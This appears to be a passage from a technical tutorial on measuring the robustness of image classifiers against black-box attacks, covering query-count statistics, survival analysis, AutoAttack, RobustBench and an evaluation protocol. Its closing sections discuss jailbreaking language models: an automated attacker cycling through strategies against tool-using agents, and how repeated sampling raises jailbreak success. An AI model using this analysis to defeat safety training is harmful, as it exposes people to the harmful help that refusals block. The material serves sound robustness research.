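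AutoAttack also counts the best of several attempts on each image, but the attempts are different attacks instead of repeated runs of one. In the 50-image example, the first attack alone left robust accuracy at 54%, and the second lowered it to 52% by fooling the network on one more image. So when a paper compares one run of a black-box attack with AutoAttack, part of the gap may come from comparing one attempt with several.

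## How query counts are reported when many attacks fail

Papers on black-box attacks usually report a success rate and the mean and median number of queries. A failed run ends only when the budget runs out, so it has no query count of its own, and papers usually leave failures out of both averages. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per image, which they call standard in the literature, and state that they calculate query statistics from successful attacks only. *BlackboxBench* also rates query attacks by these three numbers, and considers an attack better if it has a higher success rate and lower query counts.

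Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count makes little difference when nearly every attack succeeds. On an adversarially trained network, however, more than half of the attacks may fail, and the average then omits the images on which the defence worked. *BlackboxBench* finds that all kinds of query attack need more queries for images far from the model's decision boundary, so these images are the most likely to reach the budget and drop out of the average.

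The linear classifier from earlier shows how misleading the mean over successful attacks can be. If the clean margins are evenly spread from 0 to $\epsilon$, the attack succeeds on every input and takes 1,536 queries on average. If a defence then leaves the easiest fifth of the inputs unchanged and raises the margins of the rest above $\epsilon$, the attack fails on 80% of the inputs. But the mean over successes falls from 1,536 to 307, which wrongly suggests that the defence made the model easier to attack.

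### The Parsimonious attack's averages

The capped mean, which counts each failure at the full budget, is easy to calculate from published figures. If an attack with a budget of $B$ queries succeeds on a share $S(B)$ of the inputs, and the successes take $m$ queries on average, the capped mean is

$$C(B) = S(B)\,m + (1 - S(B))\,B .$$

Moon and colleagues report the following figures for their Parsimonious attack on a normally trained ImageNet network and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

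| | Normal network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Success rate | 98.5% | 48.0% |
| Mean over successes | 722 | 1,261 |
| Median over successes | 237 | 356 |
| Capped mean | 861 | 11,005 |
| Median over all attacked images | just above 237 | above 20,000 |

On the robust network, successful attacks contribute $0.48 \times 1{,}261 \approx 605$ queries to the capped mean, and failed attacks contribute $0.52 \times 20{,}000 = 10{,}400$. Compared with the normal network, the robust network has a mean over successes 1.7 times as high and a capped mean 12.8 times as high.

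The medians differ even more. The median of 356 queries covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. Since it succeeded on fewer than half, the median over all images is above 20,000, but we can't tell from the experiment how far above.

These ratios show only how much the treatment of failures affects the reported results. Like the gap between the two success rates, they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

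### Robust networks that look cheap to attack

*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) gives a closer comparison of six score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, all with a radius of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The paper's own method, the Simulator Attack, trains a network to imitate how other models respond to attacks, then sends most of the queries to that network instead of the target. RGF estimates gradients from random directions, much like NES. P-RGF adds a substitute model, and Meta Attack uses a network trained to predict gradients.

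The table compares a normally trained PyramidNet with an adversarially trained network based on ResNet-50. The capped means are calculated from the published figures, assuming that each success rate covers all attacked images.

| Attack | Success, normal | Success, robust | Mean over successes, normal | Mean over successes, robust | Capped mean, normal | Capped mean, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
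| NES | 86.8% | 16.8% | 1,559 | 858 | 2,673 | 8,464 |
| RGF | 99.0% | 22.4% | 955 | 973 | 1,045 | 7,978 |
| P-RGF | 97.3% | 22.4% | 742 | 1,158 | 992 | 8,019 |
| Simulator Attack | 96.5% | 32.3% | 779 | 1,529 | 1,102 | 7,264 |
| Meta Attack | 90.6% | 18.4% | 3,456 | 1,894 | 4,071 | 8,508 |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 34.8% | 1,015 | 1,941 | 1,051 | 7,195 |

The published mean query counts must leave out failed attacks. NES failed on 83.2% of images on the robust network, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise its mean from 858 to at least 8,320.

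NES has a lower mean query count on the robust network than on the normal one (858 versus 1,559) and a lower median (200 versus 600), although its success rate is 70 percentage points lower. Its capped mean is higher on the robust network, at 8,464 versus 2,673. The architectures differ, but that probably isn't the main reason for the higher capped mean, because NES had capped means of only about 3,190 to 3,500 on the three other normal networks that Ma and colleagues tested.

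The choice of average also changes which attack looks best on the robust network. NES has the lowest mean query count over successes and Bandits the highest, but Bandits has the lowest capped mean of the six attacks and NES the second highest.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the Simulator Attack needs fewer queries than Bandits on the robust network at a comparable success rate. Its mean is lower (1,529 against 1,941), but the capped means are almost equal, with Bandits very slightly ahead. Bandits also succeeded on 25 more of the 1,000 images. If it matched the Simulator Attack's average on 323 of its successes and took about 7,300 queries on each of the other 25, its mean would be 1,941. The Simulator Attack's lower mean could therefore come entirely from failing on images where Bandits eventually succeeded.

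### Rankings that reverse

This happens with attacks other than Bandits too. Moon and colleagues point out that a stronger attack can have a higher average query count because it fools difficult images shortly before the budget runs out. A weaker attack fails on those images, so its average leaves out the queries it spent on them.

This can happen on normally trained networks too, if the attacks are weak enough. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks that use only predicted labels on a normally trained ResNet-50, with a radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries on the images where it succeeded, with a median of 401. RayS, which searches by flipping the signs of smaller and smaller blocks, averaged 1,243.5, with a median of 721. But HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of the images, while RayS succeeded on 98.8%. If each failure is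 counted as 10,000 queries, the means are about 8,885 for HopSkipJump and 1,349 for RayS.

Those success rates make HopSkipJump clearly the worse choice, but the $\ell_2$ results of Andriushchenko and colleagues are easier to misread. They ran Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA-DCT, the low-frequency version of SimBA, on a normally trained Inception v3 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

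| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Mean where all three attacks succeed | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,732 |

When queries are averaged over all of each attack's successes, Square Attack appears to need 1.7 times as many as SimBA-DCT. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that difficult images were inflating Square Attack's average, so they recalculated the means over only the images where all three attacks succeeded. On those images, Square Attack needs little more than half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. The order also reverses on a ResNet-50, where SimBA-DCT averages 582 queries and Square Attack 616 over all successes, but 563 and 287 on the shared images.

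SimBA-DCT's mean on Inception v3 hardly changes on the shared images, which suggests that they include nearly all of its successes. If so, the shared images make up about 64% of all images tested, and Square Attack averaged roughly 2,800 queries on the additional 28% that it fooled.

SimBA's design may explain why its successes come early. With its usual perpendicular steps of length 0.2, the perturbation reaches the limit of 5 after 625 accepted steps. If Andriushchenko and colleagues used that length, each run either succeeded by then or had no room left to enlarge the perturbation. A failed run might therefore have stopped long before 10,000 queries. The capped mean measures the number of queries until success, up to the budget, which isn't necessarily the number an attacker would make.

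### What the shared images leave out

Comparing attacks only on the images that all of them fool removes one source of bias, because every mean then covers the same images. This shows which attack is faster on those images, but they are the easy ones, and the weakest attack largely determines which images are included. If the comparison included HopSkipJump on the ResNet-50 above, at most 12.7% of the images would remain. Dropping HopSkipJump could change the average of every other attack, even though their results on each image would stay the same.

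This method can't show how much a defence helps, because it leaves out every image that the defence protects completely. On the images that NES also fooled, the Parsimonious attack of Moon and colleagues averaged 376 queries on the normal ImageNet network and 247 on the robust CIFAR-10 network. The robust network therefore seems to take fewer queries to attack, even though its mean over all successes is higher. One reason is that NES fooled 80.3% of the images on the normal network and only 29.5% on the robust one, so the robust network's average covers a much easier selection of images.

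Ma and colleagues also plot the average number of queries each attack needs to reach a given success rate. This compares attacks when they have fooled the same share of images, though not necessarily the same images, so an attack doesn't look worse for going on to fool harder ones. The comparison can't go past the weaker attack's success rate, which would be 16.8% for any comparison with NES on their robust network.

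### Failures as censored observations

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, and survival analysis is the set of methods for using them without discarding them or counting them as deaths.

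Let $T$ be the number of queries an attack makes up to its first success. If the attack succeeds after 356 queries, then $T = 356$, but if it fails with a budget of 20,000, we know only that $T > 20{,}000$.

The standard way to estimate a success curve from such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Let $n_q$ be the number of inputs still under attack just before query $q$, and $d_q$ the number on which the attack succeeds at that query. Then

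$$\hat{S}(Q) = 1 - \prod_{q \leq Q} \left(1 - \frac{d_q}{n_q}\right).$$

Each factor is the share of the remaining inputs that survive one more query. Multiplying the factors gives the share that survive all the queries.

If every input has the same budget, this is simply the number of successes so far divided by the number of inputs. The estimate becomes useful when some runs stop early. Suppose that an experimenter attacks 100 images and succeeds on 20 within 1,000 queries. To save money, they continue with only 40 of the 80 remaining images, chosen at random, and succeed on 10 of those by 10,000 queries. Counting the 40 abandoned images as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is too low. Discarding them gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is too high because it removes only images that had survived the first 1,000 queries. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is

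$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 40\% .$$

This is valid only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on how difficult the image is. If the experimenter had abandoned the images on which the attack was making the least progress, 40% would also be too high.

An ordinary mean of $T$ doesn't exist if some inputs have no adversarial example, because no number of queries is enough for them. Survival analysis uses the restricted mean instead, which is the average of $T$ with every value above a chosen limit replaced by that limit. With the query budget as the limit, this is the capped mean. It equals the area above the success curve:

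$$C(B) = \sum_{q=0}^{B-1} \left(1 - S(q)\right).$$

*BlackboxBench* may also report a capped mean in one of its analyses. Its formula for the average number of queries divides by all 1,000 images, which gives a capped mean if each failed attack is counted at the maximum number of queries.

A capped mean is also meaningless without its cap. By the same formula, raising the budget by one query adds $1 - S(B)$, the share of inputs that the attack hasn't yet fooled. Each extra query at the end of the budget adds 0.52 to the capped mean on Moon and colleagues' robust network, but only 0.015 on the normal network.

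Part of the ratio of 12.8 therefore comes from the robust network's larger budget. Its capped mean at 10,000 queries can't be calculated exactly from the published figures, but it must be between about 5,540 and 5,810. Counting failures at 10,000 instead of 20,000 gives 5,805, and capping any successes that took more than 10,000 queries would lower this by at most about 265, given the published mean and median. The ratio is between 6.4 and 6.7 with both budgets at 10,000, and would be between 10.9 and 12.8 with both at 20,000, depending on how many of the normal network's remaining images the attack would succeed on.

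### A survival analysis of attacks on language-model agents

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply survival analysis to attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. An automated attacker tries up to ten strategies in turn to get the agent to help with a harmful task. It sends at most ten messages per strategy and stops at the first success. Talokar and colleagues treat tasks that survive all ten strategies as right-censored and plot Kaplan–Meier curves of the share of successes after each strategy.

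They summarise each curve with a number they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, which is the sum of its heights:

$$\text{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} S(s).$$

A higher RMJD means earlier or more frequent success. Suppose an attacker succeeds on half of the tasks with each of two agents, always at the first strategy with one and always at the tenth with the other. Both success rates are 50%, but the RMJD is 5 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The capped means are 5.5 and 10 strategies. RMJD and the capped mean contain nearly the same information, since the capped mean equals $10 - \text{RMJD} + S(10)$. RMJD therefore depends on the maximum number of strategies, as the capped mean does. It also counts every strategy as one unit of effort, although some take more messages than others.

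Talokar and colleagues also compare the hazard, the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. They use a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor such as the language of the attack multiplies the hazard, while allowing each harmful task its own level of difficulty. An experimenter could compare a normal and a robust image classifier in the same way, treating each image as a task. But this simple version of the model assumes that the multiplier is the same for all images and query counts. That assumption would be hard to defend for adversarial training, which can slow the attack on some images and make it impossible on others.

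### Equal at 1,000 queries, far apart at 100,000

Even a well-chosen average can give the wrong order if the budget is small. Take two made-up models and write the success curve as before, $S(Q) = p \times G(Q)$, where $p$ is the attackable fraction. Let the attack find adversarial examples at a gradually slowing rate,

$$G(Q) = \frac{Q}{Q + h},$$

so that half of the attackable inputs fall within $h$ queries. Model A has few attackable inputs but they fall quickly ($p = 0.2$, $h = 250$). Model B has many that fall slowly ($p = 0.8$, $h = 4{,}000$).

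| Budget | Success rate, A | Success rate, B | Mean over successes, A | Mean over successes, B | Capped mean, A | Capped mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 250 | 460 | 880 | 910 |
| 10,000 | 19.5% | 57.1% | 700 | 3,020 | 8,190 | 6,010 |
| 100,000 | 20.0% | 76.9% | 1,250 | 9,550 | 80,300 | 30,400 |

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the success rates are the same, and both averages make B look slightly more robust. With a budget of 100,000, the attack succeeds on B almost four times as often as on A. The capped mean now correctly shows A as more robust, but the mean over successes is even more misleading than before, making it look as if B takes more than seven times as many queries to attack.

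Reporting the full curve of success rate against query budget avoids choosing one budget or one average. The success rate at any budget up to the maximum is a point on the curve, the capped mean is the area above it, and the median over all inputs is the budget where it crosses 50%, if it does. None of these summaries is enough to reconstruct the curve. Plotting it takes no additional queries, because the attacker already knows how many queries each success took.

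Some of the papers above include such curves. Wang and colleagues plot them for six label-only attacks. At 1,000 queries, their own two methods reach about 90% success, RayS reaches about 80%, and the other three, including HopSkipJump, reach less than 30%. Moon and colleagues add a dashed line for white-box PGD's success rate, which shows how many images are known to be attackable at budgets where the black-box attacks still fail.

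## How robust models are usually reported, and what a fair comparison needs

Papers that introduce a robust model usually give its accuracy on clean images and its robust accuracy at one radius, but rarely include a success curve. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack and compare it on the RobustBench leaderboard. Papers on black-box attacks report query counts instead, mostly for normally trained networks. As a result, readers often can't find both robust accuracy and query counts for the same model.

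### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because many defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress eight times in 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
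2. **Targeted APGD.** This takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, using a different loss.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This white-box attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to one of the same nine classes.
4. **Square Attack.** AutoAttack runs it once, with a limit of 5,000 queries. This is half the budget that is common in papers on black-box attacks.

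The different loss in the second attack fixes a common failure. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defender could cause this by multiplying all class scores by a large constant, which wouldn't change any prediction. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, is immune to this. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the untargeted version is

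$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

For scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first, the loss is −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. In tests on 43 networks, the new loss strengthened the attack more than the automatic step size did. Average accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with a well-chosen fixed step, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the new loss.

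Each attack runs only on images that the earlier attacks failed on. This saves computation without changing the final score, but it doesn't show how well Square Attack would do alone. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately. The table shows the accuracy under each one, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The radius is 4/255 on ImageNet and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
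|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
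| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

On the network from Mądry's group, Square Attack alone lowers accuracy by 34 points. In an ordinary AutoAttack run, it would lower accuracy by at most a further 0.24 points, because targeted APGD has already fooled nearly all the same images. Someone who saw only the output of that run might think that query attacks barely work on this network.

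APGD, FAB and Square Attack each fail badly on at least one network in the table, so it makes sense to combine them, but the combination can still overestimate robustness. On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, Square Attack did much better than the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues took this as a warning sign and ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result.

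### The leading entries

RobustBench uses fixed radii, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They exclude networks that have zero gradients almost everywhere, give random answers, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because no standard attack is reliable on these. If another attack beats AutoAttack on an entry, they add the lower accuracy in a "best known" column and rank the entry by it.

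These are some of the highest entries on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026:

| Rank | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 7 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
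| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it raises the top network's robust accuracy by 1.6 points. But under an APGD attack that replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, the modified network scores 0.6 points below the original. The same reversal occurs on the RaWideResNet and on the leading CIFAR-100 network. On the latter, MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, against 42.66% for the original. RobustBench doesn't flag the MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 as potentially unreliable. Its flag depends on Square Attack beating the white-box attacks, whereas a better white-box attack exposed this problem.

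*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench for ImageNet. The network with that score, a Swin-L, also uses MeanSparse. If an adapted attack lowered its score by 2.2 to 3.1 points, as on the CIFAR datasets, the network would be about as robust as the plain Swin-L, which has 59.56%.

The leaderboard is also somewhat dated, since Bunzel found no model on it from after 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims an AutoAttack result on ImageNet 11.4 percentage points above the previous record, using a giant network and web-scale training data. If the previous record was the Swin-L's, the new result would be about 71%, well above any that Bunzel found on the leaderboard.

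### What one robust accuracy can support

An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy at the stated norm and radius. One small network near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also has a proven lower bound. Its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, and at least 32.24% of images are provably safe, so the attackable fraction $p$ is between 27% and 28% of the images it classifies correctly. This guarantee comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, and the leading networks have no such guarantee.

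The score doesn't measure how many queries an attack without gradients needs. Djilani and colleagues argue that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, and in their tests on robust ImageNet networks it mostly did. Croce and Hein's results support this for some networks. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, the 13 with the highest AutoAttack scores rank in almost the same order by accuracy under Square Attack.

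Among the other 12, the relationship does not hold. The network with Jacobian regularisation, a defence that shapes the network's gradients during training, has the highest accuracy of all 25 under Square Attack (71.43%) and one of the lowest under AutoAttack (0.26%). Almost every image it classifies correctly has an adversarial example, but Square Attack found one for only 24% of them in 5,000 queries. Of the images that the network from Mądry's group classifies correctly, at least 49% have an adversarial example, and Square Attack found one for 39%. In $S(Q) = p \times G(Q)$, the first network has a $p$ close to 1 and a $G(5{,}000)$ of about 0.24, while the second has a smaller $p$ and a $G(5{,}000)$ of up to 0.79. An attacker limited to 5,000 queries would have more success with the second network, although it is far more robust.

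These results also help with the earlier question of why black-box attacks fall further behind white-box ones on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Unequal query budgets can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 5,000 queries on both datasets. It fooled 79% as many images as AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, but only 46% as many on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The radius, image size and number of classes also differ, and any of them could contribute.

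A RobustBench entry also doesn't show how a normally trained version of the same network would do. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 98 robust networks and one normal one. Bunzel tried to fill this gap with published clean accuracies for normal networks. Where he found the same architecture, the robust networks had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

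The comparison by architecture does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel says it does. The training data often differ, and the top CIFAR-10 network used 300 million additional synthetic images. For about half of the networks, he also had to substitute the accuracy of a related architecture. One robust network is 0.17 points more accurate than its substitute, probably due more to the choice of substitute than to adversarial training.

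### How papers on black-box attacks report robust models

Black-box attack papers usually have a main table of results on normally trained networks, a fixed cap such as 10,000 queries, and perhaps a smaller table with one or two robust networks. Moon and colleagues, for example, used Inception v3 in their main experiments and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in an additional test.

Djilani and colleagues surveyed the experiments behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer between models. For five of the theories, the experiments included no defended target. For three, they used networks trained against the single-step FGSM attack, but such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. Only two were tested on networks trained against PGD. The datasets, norms and radii varied widely. These are mainly studies of transfer, so the survey can't show how often papers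 on query attacks omit robust targets.

*BlackboxBench* is more thorough. It implements 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and tests normally and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using targeted and untargeted attacks under two norms. But according to Djilani and colleagues, it doesn't test the newest attacks against the strongest defences from white-box research. They also examined the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and found that none of the developers had considered whether their design could help black-box attackers.

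### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

A single robust substitute raised BASES's success on Swin-L tenfold, so a defender who wants to rule out transfer attacks has to try substitutes trained similarly to the target, including a second copy of the defended network.

A small budget has a similar effect in query attacks. Jacobian regularisation is an extreme case, but not the only one. Croce and colleagues describe a leaderboard based on RayS, one of the strongest attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. The leaderboard's robust accuracies tend to be too high, even compared with the figures the defenders themselves published. A label-only attack is a legitimate test of what an attacker who sees only labels can do, but it is a mistake to use its result as an estimate of how many images have adversarial examples.

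Testing a service only with attacks designed for its type of output could easily overestimate its robustness. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found few designed for services that return only the top few scores. They adapted existing methods to this setting and beat the previous best, but still did worse than attacks that use only the top label. Since an attacker who receives scores can always ignore them, the gap must come from a weakness in the search method.

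The survey also found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same access to substitute models as the new one, and the result overturned the paper's claim that its attack was better. A weak baseline makes a new attack look stronger than it is, and if a defender then uses that attack as the strongest available test, the defence can look more robust than it is.

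### Checking whether an attack has done its work

Carlini and colleagues' checklist advises running attacks until they converge. A simple test for a query attack is to double the budget. If the success rate rises by several points, the attack hasn't converged. If it doesn't rise, the attack may still have levelled off early, so the evaluator also needs a second attack.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones. On the neural level sets network in the table above, white-box APGD with the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, while the black-box Square Attack left 47.99%, so the white-box attack was clearly flawed. APGD with the better loss lowered accuracy to 41.16%. But a black-box attack that does worse doesn't prove that the white-box attack is sound, because both may have missed adversarial examples.

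Comparing defences at only one radius and one level of attack effort can also give a misleading ranking. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, plotted accuracy against the radius and against the number of steps or queries, and the order of the defences changed along both axes. Croce and colleagues criticise this benchmark for omitting some of the best defences and attacks, and for sometimes finding higher robustness than the original papers reported, so stronger attacks might have changed some of the rankings. But the ranking also changes in Croce and Hein's own figures, where the Jacobian network is first under a 5,000-query attack and near the bottom under AutoAttack.

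Suya and colleagues add that evaluators should count running time. Papers on transfer attacks usually compare methods at the same number of steps on the substitute model, but some methods take much longer per step. Given equal time, the faster methods can take more steps and reach higher success rates.

Time can matter for query attacks as well. Suppose a service takes 0.1 seconds to answer each query. An attack that makes 1,000 queries with almost no computation between them takes 100 seconds. An attack that needs only 200 queries but spends two seconds on a substitute model before each one takes 420 seconds. An attacker in a hurry would prefer the first attack, but the second is better if queries are expensive or the service limits them.

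### When a small budget is the right test

Results at 1,000 queries matter because, as Suya and colleagues point out, services may limit the rate of queries, queries cost money, and an attacker may not want to attract attention. Some attackers can't query the target at all. For example, a malware writer may have no access to the classifier on the victim's computer.

Other attackers have practically no limit on queries. If a company ships a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights, the device's owner can query it as often as they like. An attacker might also have their own copy of the same product.

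An average over test images assumes that the attacker has to fool the model on a particular image. An attacker who can use any image can try each one for a small number of queries before switching to the next. If 100 queries are enough to fool the model on 5% of images, this attacker would need to try about 20 images on average, using at most about 2,000 queries, even if the median image takes more than 100,000. The start of the success curve is the most important part for this attacker, while someone who has to change one specific prediction also needs to know the success rate at large query budgets.

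Some defences add random noise, alter the returned scores or process images before classification to make queries less useful. Others monitor for suspicious series of similar queries. These defences can make an attack much harder, but they don't remove the underlying network's adversarial examples, and an attacker who knows about the defence may find a way around it. A comparison meant to measure adversarial training should leave these defences out or apply them equally to both networks.

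### A protocol for comparing the two kinds of model

An experimenter who wants to know what adversarial training does to a black-box attack needs two networks that differ only in training method:

1. Train both networks with the same architecture and the same data, including any synthetic or unlabelled images. State the radius used in adversarial training.
2. Draw one random sample of test images and use it for both networks. Report the clean accuracy of each network on it.
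3. Attack both networks with the same goal, norm and radius, and with the same access to scores or labels. Repeat this at two or three radii if possible.
4. Use at least two attacks that search in different ways. Tune each one separately for each network, on images outside the test sample and with the same number of trial settings.
5. Continue to a stated cap, such as 100,000 queries, and record the query at which each success occurs. Keep Square Attack's schedule fixed for the whole curve.
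6. Run AutoAttack on the same images as a white-box reference, along with an adapted attack if the network has unusual components.
7. Plot the success curves with a logarithmic query axis and confidence intervals, and publish the result for each image.

It is better to use the same attack method and tuning effort on both networks but tune the settings separately for each, as in step 4. Settings that suit a normal network can work poorly on a robust one, and the resulting difference in attack success would then look like an effect of adversarial training.

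With the data for each image, a reader can later calculate all the usual success rates and compare the two networks on only the images that both classify correctly.

A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase in queries the same width. On a linear axis that ends at 100,000, the first 1,000 queries take up only 1% of the width, although most attacks on normal networks succeed within them. The logarithmic axis also helps to separate the two effects of adversarial training. If training only made every attack take five times as many queries, the curve would move to the right and keep its shape. If training only removed adversarial examples from a random half of the images, the curve would drop to half its height without moving sideways. Real curves will probably show some of both effects.

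The same plot should show the white-box reference as a horizontal line. This line should count every image for which AutoAttack or any of the black-box attacks found an adversarial example. The distance between the line and the end of an attack's success curve shows how many of these images that attack missed.

Such an experiment takes a manageable amount of computation. With 1,000 images and a cap of 100,000 queries per image, an attack makes at most 100 million queries per network, which would take about 28 hours on a computer that classifies 1,000 images per second. If that is too long, the experimenter can continue after 10,000 queries with a random subset of the images that the attack has not yet broken, and use the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

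For a success rate $s$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$s \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} .$$

Moon and colleagues' success rate of 48.0% on 1,000 images therefore has an interval of about ±3 points, from 44.9% to 51.1%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many images. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

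When two attacks run on the same images, the experimenter should compare the results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 480 of 1,000 images and the other on 472, with 24 images where only the first succeeds and 16 where only the second does. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.0. Treating the two results as independent would make the interval more than three times as wide. The same method works for comparing two networks on the images that both classify correctly.

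These intervals account only for the choice of images. Two networks with the same architecture and training method can still differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. To support a claim about adversarial training in general, the experimenter would need to train several networks of each kind and report how much the curves vary between them.

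## Repeated attempts against adversarially trained language models

When a language model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, an attacker tries to make it comply with one, which researchers call a jailbreak. Each query counts as one attempt, in which the attacker submits a prompt and receives a response. The model picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it may refuse a prompt one time and comply with the same prompt the next. There is no correct class to compare the response with, so a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

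Adversarial training for language models works much as it does for image classifiers, but uses adversarial prompts instead of altered images. However, most experiments with repeated attempts use chat models with ordinary safety training, which relies on example refusals and human ratings. These experiments show how attack success depends on the number of attempts, but not the effect of adversarial training.

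### Success within k attempts

Suppose that each attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, whatever happened on the other attempts. (This is a chance per attempt, unlike the attackable fraction $p$.) All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The share of $N$ requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is therefore, on average,

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^k \right].$$

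For a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) puts the chance of at least one success at about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400, even though the model is no more likely to comply on the last attempt than on the first.

The success rate at one attempt doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. A 1% rate could come from a model where every request has a 1% chance per attempt, or from a model where one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do.

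| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

Models A and B are the two extremes. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that any model with a 1% success rate at one attempt must have a rate between 1% and 63% at 100 independent attempts. Given enough requests, two attempts per request would be enough to tell A from B, because both attempts would succeed on one request in 10,000 with model A and on one in 100 with model B.

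The image classifiers discussed so far give the same answer to the same image every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker. More queries help only because the attacker tries different images, and success can't exceed the attackable fraction. A language model that samples from its full range of possible responses has no such useful limit, because every response has some probability, however small. The attack is practical only if the response the attacker wants is likely enough to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

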